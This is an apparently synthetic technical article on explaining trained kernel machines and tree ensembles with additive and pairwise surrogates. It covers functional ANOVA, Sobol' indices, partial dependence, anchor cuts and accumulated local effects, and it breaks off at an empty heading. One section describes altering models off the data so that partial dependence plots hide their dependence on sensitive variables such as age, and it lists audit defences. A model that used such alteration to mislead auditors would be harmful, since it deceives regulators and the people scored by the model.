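# Explaining trained kernel machines and tree ensembles with additive and pairwise surrogate models

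## What an additive surrogate is and what it approximates

An additive surrogate is a simple model that approximates the output of a more complicated trained model as the sum of a constant and one curve for each input variable. Each curve can be plotted, so a reader can see how a predicted house price changes with income, or a predicted risk with age. A pairwise surrogate adds surfaces for chosen pairs of variables to capture cases where the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. The approach belongs to interpretable machine learning, which studies how to make predictive models understandable to people. Its mathematics comes from statistics and is decades older than the models it is used to explain.

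### Two kinds of model that resist reading

A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing the new input with points from its training data. The support vector machine is the best-known example. The output is a weighted sum of similarities,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are stored training points, the wᵢ are weights that training has set, and the kernel K is a formula for how alike two inputs are. A common choice is the polynomial kernel, K(x, x′) = (γ x·x′ + c)ᵈ, in which x·x′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and γ, c and d are settings. Every number in the formula is open to inspection, but the weights attach to training points and not to variables. A large weight on the seventeenth training point means that this point pulls hard on the predictions, and gives no idea what age or income does. With d = 3, each stored point also contributes products of up to three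 variables, all piled on top of one another.

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is income above 40,000?") and returns one constant for each box. A random forest averages many such trees. A gradient boosting machine adds them up, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. One small tree is easy to follow, but a large ensemble is hard to follow. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, used ensembles of 5,000 trees each for a dataset of Californian house prices with only eight predictors. In such an ensemble, each variable's influence is spread over thousands of splits, most of them inside boxes that other variables have already cut.

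### Working from the model's outputs

An analyst can study the trained model, f, without examining its internals. The analyst evaluates f at many inputs (each evaluation is a query), records the outputs and fits a surrogate, g, to them. Bastian and Rabitz call their approach a wrapper because it works from a finished model's outputs, without refitting the model or changing its settings. In *midr*, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) call methods that need only a model's input-output behaviour "model-agnostic", and their R package builds surrogates of this sort. Such surrogates are global, meaning that they cover the whole range of inputs rather than only the neighbourhood of one prediction.

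The surrogate approximates the model, which is not the same as approximating the world. If the model has picked up a false pattern, a good surrogate will reproduce that pattern. The measure of success is therefore fidelity, the closeness of g to f, and not accuracy on the true labels. The usual yardstick is

R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var f(X),

where E is an average over the reference distribution, the distribution of inputs on which the analyst wants the explanation to hold. A surrogate that is always right scores 1, and one that merely returns the model's average output scores 0. Asashiba and colleagues report the complement, 1 − R², as the "uninterpreted variation ratio".

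### Main effects and interactions

*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) says that two variables interact if the change in output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. An analyst can study two variables separately if they don't interact. The function 2x₁ + x₂² has no interaction. In x₁x₂, increasing x₁ by 1 changes the output by x₂, so no curve for x₁ alone can describe the effect of x₁.

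To draw a curve for one variable anyway, an analyst has to do something about the others, and the standard answer is to average over them. The partial dependence of f on xⱼ, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(xⱼ, X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the remaining variables, varying as they do in the data. For house prices, the partial dependence at an income of 50,000 is the average prediction after the analyst has set every record's income to 50,000 and left the rest of the record as it was. The two-variable version fixes a pair and averages over everything else.

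Such averages alone do not determine what counts as a main effect and what counts as an interaction. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues point out that one can move effects freely between the two without changing any of the model's predictions. For example, suppose the function is again x₁x₂ and both variables average 1. An analyst could report it as a single interaction with no main effects, or rewrite it as 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which has two main effects and a smaller interaction. Both versions are correct, but their plots look very different.

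The functional ANOVA decomposition removes the ambiguity. (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance; chemists and engineers know the same construction as high dimensional model representation, or HDMR.) It splits any function with finite variance into terms of increasing order:

f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ).

With n variables there are 2ⁿ terms. Eight variables give one constant, 8 main effects, 28 pairwise interactions and 219 terms of higher order, which is why anyone who wants readable plots hopes that the early terms do most of the work. When the inputs are independent of one another, each term has an explicit formula:

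- The constant is the mean output, f₀ = E[f(X)].
- A main effect is the mean output given one variable, less the constant: fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(X) | xⱼ] − f₀.
- A pairwise interaction is what remains for the pair: fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[f(X) | xⱼ, xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀.

The same subtraction gives the higher-order terms. When the inputs are independent, knowing xⱼ gives no information about the other variables, so the conditional mean E[f(X) | xⱼ] equals the partial dependence, and a main effect is a partial dependence curve shifted to average zero. When the inputs are correlated, the conditional mean and the partial dependence differ, and these formulas no longer hold. In the x₁x₂ example, the formulas give the second analyst's version.

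### Why the variances add up, and what follows for fidelity

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, builds the decomposition on the requirement that every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own variables. This makes any two different terms uncorrelated. At least one of them contains a variable that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that variable gives zero, because the term without the variable stays fixed while the term with it averages to zero. All the cross-products therefore vanish from the mean of the squared sum, and the variance of f is the sum of the variances of its terms.

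Dividing each term's variance by the total gives its share, often called a Sobol′ index. The shares are never negative and sum to 1. The order-1 share is the sum over all main effects, and the order-2 share adds all the pairwise interactions.

These sums are ceilings on fidelity. Let h be the constant plus the main effects of f, and let g be any additive surrogate at all, however an analyst arrived at it. The error splits as f − g = (f − h) + (h − g). The first bracket holds only interactions. The second is a sum of one-variable functions, and the same averaging argument shows that it is uncorrelated with the first. Hence

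E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − h)²] + E[(h − g)²].

The first part does not depend on g, and the second is zero exactly when g equals h. The maximum R² is therefore the order-1 share for an additive surrogate and the order-2 share for a surrogate with all pairs. If the surrogate includes only some pairs, the maximum is the order-1 share plus the shares of those pairs. More queries or more flexible curves can raise a surrogate's R² to this maximum but not above it.

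This result depends on averaging over the other variables. Holding them at one reference point takes less computation, but Rahman (2013) proved in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions* that if the point is chosen at random, the expected squared error is at least four times that of the ANOVA sum for an additive approximation, and at least eight times for one that also includes pairwise terms.

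The ceiling depends on the reference distribution as well as on the model. Bastian and Rabitz show that for a product of n independent variables with the same mean and standard deviation, the shares depend only on n and the ratio of standard deviation to mean. For ten variables with a ratio of one quarter, the order-1 share is 0.75. If the variables are uniform between 0 and 1, where the ratio is about 0.58, the order-1 share falls to 0.20 and the order-2 share is 0.50. A description of a model as "nearly additive" is therefore incomplete without the input distribution.

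### The Ishigami function

A standard test case shows all of this in closed form. The Ishigami function is

f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with the three inputs independent and uniform on [−π, π]. Three averages are enough to decompose it: sin x₁ averages 0, sin² x₂ averages ½, and x₃⁴ averages π⁴/5, or about 19.48.

The constant is 7 × ½ = 3.5, because both terms that contain sin x₁ average to zero. Fixing x₁ and averaging over the other variables gives (1 + 0.1 × 19.48) sin x₁ + 3.5, and subtracting the constant leaves a main effect of about 2.95 sin x₁. The main effect of x₂ is 7 sin² x₂ − 3.5, which equals −3.5 cos 2x₂. The main effect of x₃ is zero, because both terms that contain sin x₁ average to zero at every value of x₃, leaving only the constant. For the pair (x₁, x₃), subtracting the constant and the main effects leaves an interaction of 0.1 (x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin x₁.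 The other two pairwise terms and the three-way term are zero.

A sine or cosine wave has a variance of half its squared amplitude, which gives the first two variances below. The interaction's variance also depends on the variance of x₃⁴, which is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25, or about 675.

| Term | Formula | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.95 sin x₁ | 4.35 | 0.31 |
| x₂ | −3.5 cos 2x₂ | 6.13 | 0.44 |
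| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.1 (x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin x₁ | 3.37 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 13.84 | 1 (before rounding) |

The order-1 share is 0.76, so the best additive surrogate leaves 0.24 of the variance unexplained. Adding one pairwise term, for x₁ and x₃, makes the surrogate exact. The shortcut with a random reference point has an expected error four times as large as the best additive surrogate's, or 0.97 of the variance, which is hardly better than always predicting the mean.

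The variable x₃ affects the function's output even though its curve in an additive surrogate is a flat line at zero, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the model ignores it. It sets the height of the wave in x₁, from 1 when x₃ = 0 to about 10.7 when x₃ = ±π. At x₁ = π/2 and x₂ = 0, the function moves between those two values as x₃ changes, while the best additive surrogate stays at 2.95. The flat line correctly shows an average in which positive and negative values of sin x₁ cancel, but it is a poor guide to any single prediction. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. In a model containing 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal chance, the main effect of x₁ is zero although its slope is always either 3 or −3.

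Trained models have no closed form, so the share of their variance that a low-order surrogate can reproduce has to be estimated. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) estimated it for XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, on six tabular datasets, using a version of the decomposition that allows for dependent inputs. Main effects alone reproduced 91% of the model's variance on census incomes and 86% on a superconductivity dataset with 81 variables. On the other four datasets, main effects and pairs together reproduced between 85% and 92%. The fit used a deliberately simple set of polynomials, so a more flexible surrogate of the same order might do better.

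### From Hoeffding to trained models

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948, in work on the large-sample behaviour of a class of statistics. Ilya Sobol′ used it in a 1969 book on numerical integration, under the name "decomposition into summands of different dimensions", and in 1990 adapted it to find which inputs of a mathematical model matter. In 2001 he wrote that the main advance was an algorithm for estimating the shares of variance from values of the function alone, and that the definition of the shares was fairly obvious. Because the algorithm needs only these values, the method can be applied to trained models as well as physical simulations, since querying a model returns such a value.

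Herschel Rabitz, a chemist, had meanwhile suggested that low-order interactions dominate in many scientific models, and in 1999 he and Ömer Alış developed the decomposition as high-dimensional model representation (HDMR). Sobol′ responded by proving that if one keeps only the terms up to a given order, the relative error is 1 minus the sum of their shares of the variance, so one can test Rabitz's suggestion on a particular model by estimating those shares. Charles Stone extended the theory to dependent inputs in 1994, and Giles Hooker recast it in 2007 as an optimisation problem that defines all the terms together.

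Bastian and Rabitz brought these ideas to machine learning in 2018, proposing HDMR as a wrapper that turns a "black box" into a "glass box". They gave constructions for kernel machines and for ensembles of decision trees, and tried them on the Ishigami function, among other cases. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gave an explicit formula for the decomposition when inputs are categorical. Ferrere and colleagues then gave one for continuous, dependent inputs, which requires that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that no region of the box is almost empty of data.

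## Choosing the inputs on which the model is queried

Effect curves and fidelity scores are both averages over inputs, so an analyst has to choose a reference distribution before fitting a surrogate. The trained model does not determine this distribution, because it returns an output for any row of numbers, including rows that no real case could produce.

### Four sources of query inputs

The simplest inputs to use are real data, either the training rows or held-out rows from the same population. These rows keep the correlations between variables, and R² on them measures the surrogate's fidelity on the kind of input the model receives in use. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the true distribution of the data is the correct one for interpreting a model, but add that analysts seldom know it. Real rows are only a sample from that distribution. The surrogate has few outputs to fit where the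 rows are sparse, and the analyst cannot query more rows than the dataset contains.

Shuffling each column of the table independently can produce many more inputs than the table has rows. A thousand rows with eight columns yield up to 10²⁴ combinations. Each variable keeps its own distribution but loses its correlation with the others, so the formulas for independent inputs apply and the variances of the terms add up to the total variance. Partial dependence removes only the correlation between one variable and the rest, leaving the rest correlated with one another as they are in the data.

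To sample from a uniform box, the analyst needs only a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and draws each variable independently and uniformly between them. Rare values get the same weight as common ones, which shows the ends of each curve clearly and suits tests of unusual inputs. But the results depend heavily on the limits. If all incomes are between zero and 200,000 except one of 5 million, limits of zero and 5 million will put 96% of the queries between 200,000 and 5 million.

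The remaining option is to estimate the joint distribution of the inputs and draw new rows from the estimate. This keeps the correlations and allows any number of queries. However, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many variables, and any error in the fitted density carries over into the effects.

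The choice of inputs can change the explanation a good deal, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Lengerich and colleagues decomposed the same models with inputs weighted uniformly, by their frequency in the training data, and by a mixture of the two. One model imitated COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending that guides bail decisions in the United States, and the strength of its main effects varied significantly with the weighting. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, could be interpreted differently near a value of 50 depending on the weighting.

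### Working without the training data

An outside auditor may be able to query a lender's model without having access to the lender's customer data. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) points out that realistic artificial data need a reference dataset to imitate. Without one, the auditor can only use a generic distribution, such as a standard normal, or sample each variable independently from a uniform distribution. Published statistics on each variable can improve the ranges used for uniform sampling, but they rarely show how the variables vary together.

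An analyst who has the model itself, not just access to its outputs, can sometimes choose better query inputs. A kernel machine stores training points, which can serve as queries with the correlations between their features intact. These points may be an unrepresentative sample, however. For example, a support vector machine trained to classify keeps only the points with non-zero weights, which lie close to the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. A tree ensemble stores no training points, but its split thresholds show where its output can change, and an analyst can place queries between them.

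### How correlation changes the decomposition

Real rows nearly always have correlated inputs, so the analyst needs Hooker's joint definition of the terms. The terms must sum to f, and each must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own variables, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. The interaction f₁₂ is therefore uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, but f₁ can still correlate with f₂, and f₁₂ with f₃. When the inputs are independent, all the terms are uncorrelated, which Ferrere and colleagues confirm for their 2026 construction.

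The variance of f now includes covariances:

Var f = Σᵤ Var fᵤ + Σᵤ Σᵥ≠ᵤ Cov(fᵤ, fᵥ),

where u and v run over the sets of variables. Bastian and Rabitz use a bookkeeping scheme that Li and Rabitz introduced in 2012. Each term has a structural share, which is its own variance divided by Var f, and a correlative share, which is the sum of its covariances with the other terms divided by Var f. All the shares together still sum to 1, but a correlative share can be negative, so they no longer behave like slices of a pie.

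How to calculate the ceiling on fidelity also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, the interaction is uncorrelated with every additive function, so the best additive surrogate is still the constant plus the main effects. With three or more, f₁₂ may correlate with some function of x₃, so an additive surrogate can pick up part of the interaction, and the best one need not equal the sum of the main effects. The analyst then has to find the order-1 share by fitting the best additive surrogate directly.

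### A worked example

Bastian and Rabitz work through a function small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The mean of x₁x₂ is ρ, so the constant is f₀ = 1 + ρ. The terms x₁ and x₂ already depend on one variable each. Only x₁x₂ − ρ remains to be divided between main effects and interaction.

Suppose that each main effect takes a multiple a of its squared variable, centred to average zero. The interaction is then

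f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − ρ − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1).

Hierarchical orthogonality requires this to average zero at every fixed value of x₁. Given x₁, the other input has mean ρx₁ and mean square ρ²x₁² + 1 − ρ². Substituting these gives

E[f₁₂ | x₁] = (ρ − a − aρ²)(x₁² − 1),

which is zero everywhere only if a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The main effect of x₁ is therefore

f₁(x₁) = x₁ + ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² − 1),

and that of x₂ has the same form. The partial dependence of f on x₁ is simpler. Fixing x₁ and letting x₂ vary around its mean of zero gives 1 + x₁, so the centred curve is x₁ whatever the correlation. The conditional mean gives yet another centred curve, x₁ + ρ(x₁² + x₁ − 1). Its extra ρx₁ is the effect of x₂, which tends to be high when x₁ is high.

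The variance of f is 3 + 2ρ + ρ², and that of the interaction is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²). The highest R² that an additive surrogate can reach is one minus the ratio of the interaction's variance to that of f. The table compares this maximum with the R² from adding the two partial dependence curves, or the two conditional-mean curves, with the constant set to 1 + ρ in each case.

| Correlation ρ | Best additive surrogate | Sum of partial dependence curves | Sum of conditional-mean curves |
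|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.794 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.677 | 0.238 |

The function x₁x₂ is the same in every row, but how well a sum of curves can approximate it depends on ρ. As ρ approaches 1, the two inputs coincide and the product becomes x₁², a function of one variable. The partial dependence curves do not capture this change because they are straight lines at every ρ. The conditional means do curve, but each also includes part of the other variable's effect, so their sum counts that part twice.

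At ρ = 0.5, the variance of f is 4.25. The two main effects contribute 1.32 each, their covariance of 0.58 counts twice, and the interaction adds 0.45. Computing the constant from shuffled inputs would give 1 instead of 1.5 and lower the R² of the summed partial dependence curves from 0.706 to 0.647.

The higher fidelity of the best surrogate makes its curves harder to read. At ρ = 0.5 the main effect is x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1), which falls until x₁ reaches −1.25 and then rises, although the formula for f contains no squared term. The curve correctly gives x₁'s contribution to the best additive approximation of f on correlated data. It would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the average output changes when x₁ alone changes, which the straight line shows correctly.

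Bastian and Rabitz conclude that partial dependence is accurate when the correlation is below roughly 0.3. They were comparing total variable importance in this one example, so 0.3 is not a general threshold. The gap in R² appears at lower correlations, and at 0.3 the R² values are already 0.794 and 0.705.

### What models return away from their data

Shuffled columns and uniform boxes also produce inputs that cannot exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. If the analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, they query the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. A box around California's latitudes and longitudes includes a large area of the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues found that the raw interaction surface of one house-price model put the most expensive property in the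 ocean.

The output at such points depends mainly on how the model is built. In a tree, the outermost boxes extend without limit, so an edge leaf predicts the same constant however far out the input moves. A random forest averages such constants, so its predictions never leave the range of the training targets. A boosted ensemble also becomes constant far from the training data, but it sums its trees, so an unfamiliar combination of leaves can give a total outside that range.

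Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling inputs can distort calculated effects. They trained random forests on 200 points in a square, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and an outcome that depended on x₁ alone. Near the data, the forests' predictions varied with x₁, but in the two empty corners they also varied with x₂. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also include data near one end of the diagonal, and its prediction is the average outcome there. Shuffled inputs filled the whole square, so much of the calculated effect came from these corners. In a larger simulation with ten variables, shuffling ranked two correlated variables above three others with the same coefficients. A linear model fitted to the same data kept the correct order.

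Kernel machines behave differently, in a way that depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), shrinks towards zero as the distance between inputs grows. Far from every stored point, the weighted sum vanishes, leaving only the constant that most such machines add. When queries are drawn from a wide box with many variables, most may return little besides this constant. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) describes the same behaviour in Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic kernel machines whose predictions return to the prior mean, the value assumed before any data arrived. The values of a polynomial kernel of degree d can instead grow as the d-th power of the distance, so a few remote queries can dominate an average.

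*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures one consequence by treating the sum of a model's partial dependence curves as a predictor, then fitting a weight to each curve and recording the improvement. Refitting cannot help when the inputs are independent. The gain was roughly 1–2% at a correlation of 0.30, 4–18% at 0.60 and 4–59% at 0.85. The paper suggests that curves from tree ensembles keep about the right scale, while Gaussian-kernel support vector machines return inflated or deflated values off the data, but it did not test this explanation directly. A small gain does not prove that the curves are sound. In the worked example above, refitting would gain nothing at any correlation, because the partial dependence curves have the right slope and lack only the bend.

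### Whether behaviour off the data matters

Hooker and Mentch object that effects computed this way give great weight to predictions nobody needs. One remedy they recommend is fitting an additive model to the trained model's outputs at real data points, which involves no extrapolation. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) likewise argues that weighting by the joint density largely avoids the problem and that imposing independence does not remove it. It proposes accumulated local effects, which average small changes in the output close to the data.

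The purpose of the explanation can justify querying the model on unrealistic inputs. To find out what an input does inside a model, an analyst sets that input and leaves the others alone. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) describes this as a causal intervention, which is supposed to break the input's correlations with the others. On this view, conditioning on the observed correlations answers a different question. An auditor may also want to know how the model handles unusual inputs, because a lending model will score an applicant unlike any in its records, or one whose form contains a typing error, and somebody is responsible for the result.

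Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is right in general. They studied Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs, and compared credit risk with biological discovery. A rejected borrower wants to know which changes would alter the score, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist wants to learn which genes carry information about an outcome, so the explanation should take the correlations between genes into account.

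Explanations that are true to the model can differ greatly between models that make almost the same predictions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every record, and one model returns x₁ while another returns x₂. Partial dependence assigns the whole effect to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) treats this instability formally. The difference might matter a great deal to a regulator, for instance if the law forbids the use of x₂, but it should not matter to someone who wants to learn about the world from the model.

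Dividing the input space into regions sometimes removes the need to choose between varying features independently and varying them as they do in the data. Herbinger and colleagues consider a model containing x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is −1 or 1 and x₄ is centred on x₃. The effect of x₄ is 2x₄ if x₃ varies independently, but it has an additional curved term if x₃ varies as it does in the data. The two versions agree when x₃ is fixed. Their algorithm searches for regions of this kind, but it produces one explanation per region instead of one for the whole model.

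Real rows are the better default for a surrogate meant to summarise a model's ordinary predictions. Computing R² again on shuffled rows requires only more queries. If the second figure is much lower, the surrogate does not describe the model's behaviour on unusual combinations of inputs, and an auditor should examine those separately.

### Models altered to mislead

A modeller can also make an explanation misleading by changing the model's outputs on inputs unlike the real data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, did this to trained models while keeping nearly all their original predictions on other inputs. The partial dependence plots changed completely. In models of car insurance claims and reoffending, the plots for sensitive variables such as age became roughly flat, although the predictions still depended on age. This matters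 because the association of US insurance regulators, in its guidance, expects insurers that use tree-based models to supply plots of each predictor's effect.

Modest correlations were enough for the method to work. In a simulation with six variables and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept about 92% of the original outputs, but its plots showed almost no effect for a variable that mattered and a clear effect for one that did not. The method assumes that the auditor cannot inspect the model's code, and it fails if the targeted variable is independent of all the others.

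Xin and colleagues suggest several defences. An auditor can plot a separate curve for every record instead of the average alone, since the altered outputs tend to be extreme. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles reveals much less. An auditor can also fit an additive surrogate to the model's outputs and compare its curves with the partial dependence plots. Fitting the surrogate at real rows avoids querying the model in the region where most of the alterations lie, so the surrogate mainly reflects the predictions that people receive. Disagreement between the two is a reason for suspicion, but correlation alone can cause it, as it did for the unaltered function in the worked example.

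## Estimating effects by averaging the model's outputs

After choosing the query rows, an analyst can calculate each curve and surface directly from the model's outputs, one term at a time, without fitting a regression. The usual estimators are sample partial dependence, cuts through a single reference point, and accumulated local effects. If the model is additive, all of them give the same curves up to a vertical shift. They differ when the model contains interactions, because a variable's effect then varies across rows and each estimator combines those effects differently.

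### Sample partial dependence

The sample version of partial dependence replaces the expectation with an average over N query rows. To draw the curve for xⱼ, the analyst chooses a grid of values, preferably quantiles of the data, and does the following for each value v:

1. Write v into column j of every row, leaving the other columns alone.
2. Query the model on the N altered rows.
3. Average the outputs and subtract f̂₀, the model's mean output on the unaltered rows.

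In symbols, with x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th row,

f̂ⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, x⁽ⁱ⁾₋ⱼ) − f̂₀.

For a pair, the analyst overwrites two columns at once, with values v and w, and also subtracts the two curves:

f̂ⱼₖ(v, w) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, w, x⁽ⁱ⁾₋ⱼₖ) − f̂ⱼ(v) − f̂ₖ(w) − f̂₀.

The subtraction removes what the two variables contribute separately. If f is a(xⱼ) + b(xₖ) plus some function of the other variables, the two-variable average is a(v) + b(w) plus a constant. The subtracted terms add up to the same expression, so the surface is zero everywhere. When the surface is not zero, Friedman calls it the pure interaction component.

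A small example shows how to read such a surface. Suppose a model's average predictions for house prices, in thousands, are as follows, and the four combinations are equally common.

| | Suburb | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Small house | 100 | 200 |
| Large house | 300 | 600 |

The mean is 300. The main effect of size is −150 for a small house and +150 for a large one, and the main effect of location is −100 for the suburb and +100 for the centre. Subtracting the mean and main effects from the predictions leaves an interaction of +50 for a small house in the suburb or a large one in the centre, and −50 for the other two combinations. Moving a small house to the centre lowers the interaction by 100 but raises the prediction by 100, because the main effect of location rises by 200. A reader has to add the main-effect curves back to the interaction surface to see whether a change raises or lowers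 the prediction.

The number of rows limits the precision of these averages. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that the squared sampling error falls in proportion to 1/N. The centred curve of a variable that has no interactions is free of this error, because every row gives the same curve at a different height. They also compared training rows with held-out rows, using XGBoost and additive models, some of them deliberately overfitted. Averaging over the training rows caused negligible bias, which mattered less than the number of rows. They measured error against the function that generated the data, but a surrogate only has to match f, so only the sampling error is relevant to it.

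### Cuts through an anchor point

A cut involves no averaging. The analyst picks one reference input c, called the anchor, and varies one or two variables while holding all the others at their anchor values:

- The constant is f₀ = f(c).
- The curve for one variable is fⱼ(v) = f(v, c₋ⱼ) − f(c).
- The surface for a pair is fⱼₖ(v, w) = f(v, w, c₋ⱼₖ) − fⱼ(v) − fₖ(w) − f(c).

Each point on a plot needs one query instead of N. The subtraction works as it does for partial dependence, except that each term is zero when any of its variables is at its anchor value, instead of averaging to zero. The construction is also called cut-HDMR, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to Sobol′'s 1969 work.

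The terms of all orders sum exactly to f for any anchor, but the choice of anchor matters once the higher-order terms are dropped. An example is the Ishigami function, sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁, whose three inputs all have a median of zero. Anchoring at the medians gives the curve sin x₁ for x₁, where averaging gave 2.95 sin x₁, and the sum of the cuts has an R² of 0.62, against a maximum of 0.76 for any additive surrogate. Changing the anchor's third coordinate to π makes the curve for x₁ 10.7 sin x₁ and lowers R² to −1.44, much worse than always predicting the mean. With the anchor at x₁ = π/2 and x₃ = 0, the curve for x₃ is 0.1 x₃⁴, which is steep at both ends, although the average effect of x₃ is zero.

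In *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern for smooth functions with the Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of powers of the distance from a point. The cut for xⱼ collects all the terms that contain xⱼ alone, and the surface for a pair collects those that contain exactly the two variables in the pair. The omitted terms are products of distances from the anchor in three or more variables, so the error tends to grow as inputs move away from the anchor. A tree ensemble has no useful Taylor series because its output changes in steps, but the limitation is similar. A line through the anchor crosses only some of the boxes in each tree, so the cut contains no information about the rest.

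Common advice is to put the anchor somewhere central. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) recommends the mean of the inputs, or an input whose output is close to the mean output. Xiong and colleagues instead group the inputs into clusters, make a separate set of cuts through the centre of each cluster, and use the nearest set for any new input. This was more accurate than a single anchor in their tests on numerical integrals and physical equations. Its drawback as an explanation is that the reader gets a separate set of plots for each cluster.

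### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) average small changes in the output and then add them up. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* gives this procedure for one variable:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, placed at quantiles so that each interval holds about N/K rows.
2. For every row in interval m, query the model twice, with xⱼ at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and take the difference.
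3. Average the differences within each interval, add the averages from left to right, and shift the result so that its mean over the data is zero.

The formula is

f̂ⱼ(v) = Σₘ (1/Nₘ) Σᵢ [f(zₘ, x⁽ⁱ⁾₋ⱼ) − f(zₘ₋₁, x⁽ⁱ⁾₋ⱼ)] − constant,

where m runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and i over the Nₘ rows in interval m. The method needs no derivatives, so it works for trees as well as for kernel machines.

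Taking both values from the same row keeps the effect of a correlated variable out of the curve. If f is x₁ + x₂², then x₂² cancels in each row's difference, leaving zₘ − zₘ₋₁, so the accumulated curve is a straight line however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated. ALE also moves each row only to the edges of its own interval, so the queries stay near the data. For the correlated example 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the ALE curve for x₁ is x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1). At ρ = 0.5, the two ALE curves together reach an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.706 for partial dependence and 0.894 for the best additive surrogate.

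For a pair, the analyst divides the plane into K² cells and takes a difference of differences in each row. If the second variable has interval edges uₗ, this is

[f(zₘ, uₗ) − f(zₘ₋₁, uₗ)] − [f(zₘ, uₗ₋₁) − f(zₘ₋₁, uₗ₋₁)],

with the row's other values left as they are. Any part of f that depends on only one of the two variables cancels. The analyst averages within each cell and adds up the cells below and to the left of each point. The accumulated surface is zero along its lower edges, so it generally still has main effects of its own. Subtracting the ALE curves of this surface and then its mean leaves the pure interaction.

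*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables* applies this to a boosted ensemble of 6,000 trees that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, using 30,162 US census records. For 75-year-olds, the interaction surface for age and weekly hours falls by 0.5 as hours rise from 35 to 80, but the prediction rises by about 0.6 in log-odds once the curve for hours is added back. Even with this many records, some of the 2,500 cells contained no data, so their averages are undefined.

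The result also depends on the width of the intervals. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 60 data points and a function whose effect follows a sine curve over half of its range and is flat over the rest. Five equal intervals were too coarse to follow the sine curve. Fifty left about one point in each, which made the estimate erratic. The paper's algorithm, which chooses intervals of unequal width, used six for the curved half and one for the flat half. Heiß and colleagues derive the trade-off more generally. With equal numbers of rows per interval, the main part of the sampling variance grows in proportion to K/N for a variable that interacts with others, while wide intervals blur the shape of the curve.

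K has no standard value. The census example used 500 intervals for each curve, and *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based method for several types of outcome, used 20 for its survival model. An analyst can repeat the calculation with half and twice as many intervals, and should distrust any feature of the curve that appears at only one setting.

### Opposite effects that cancel

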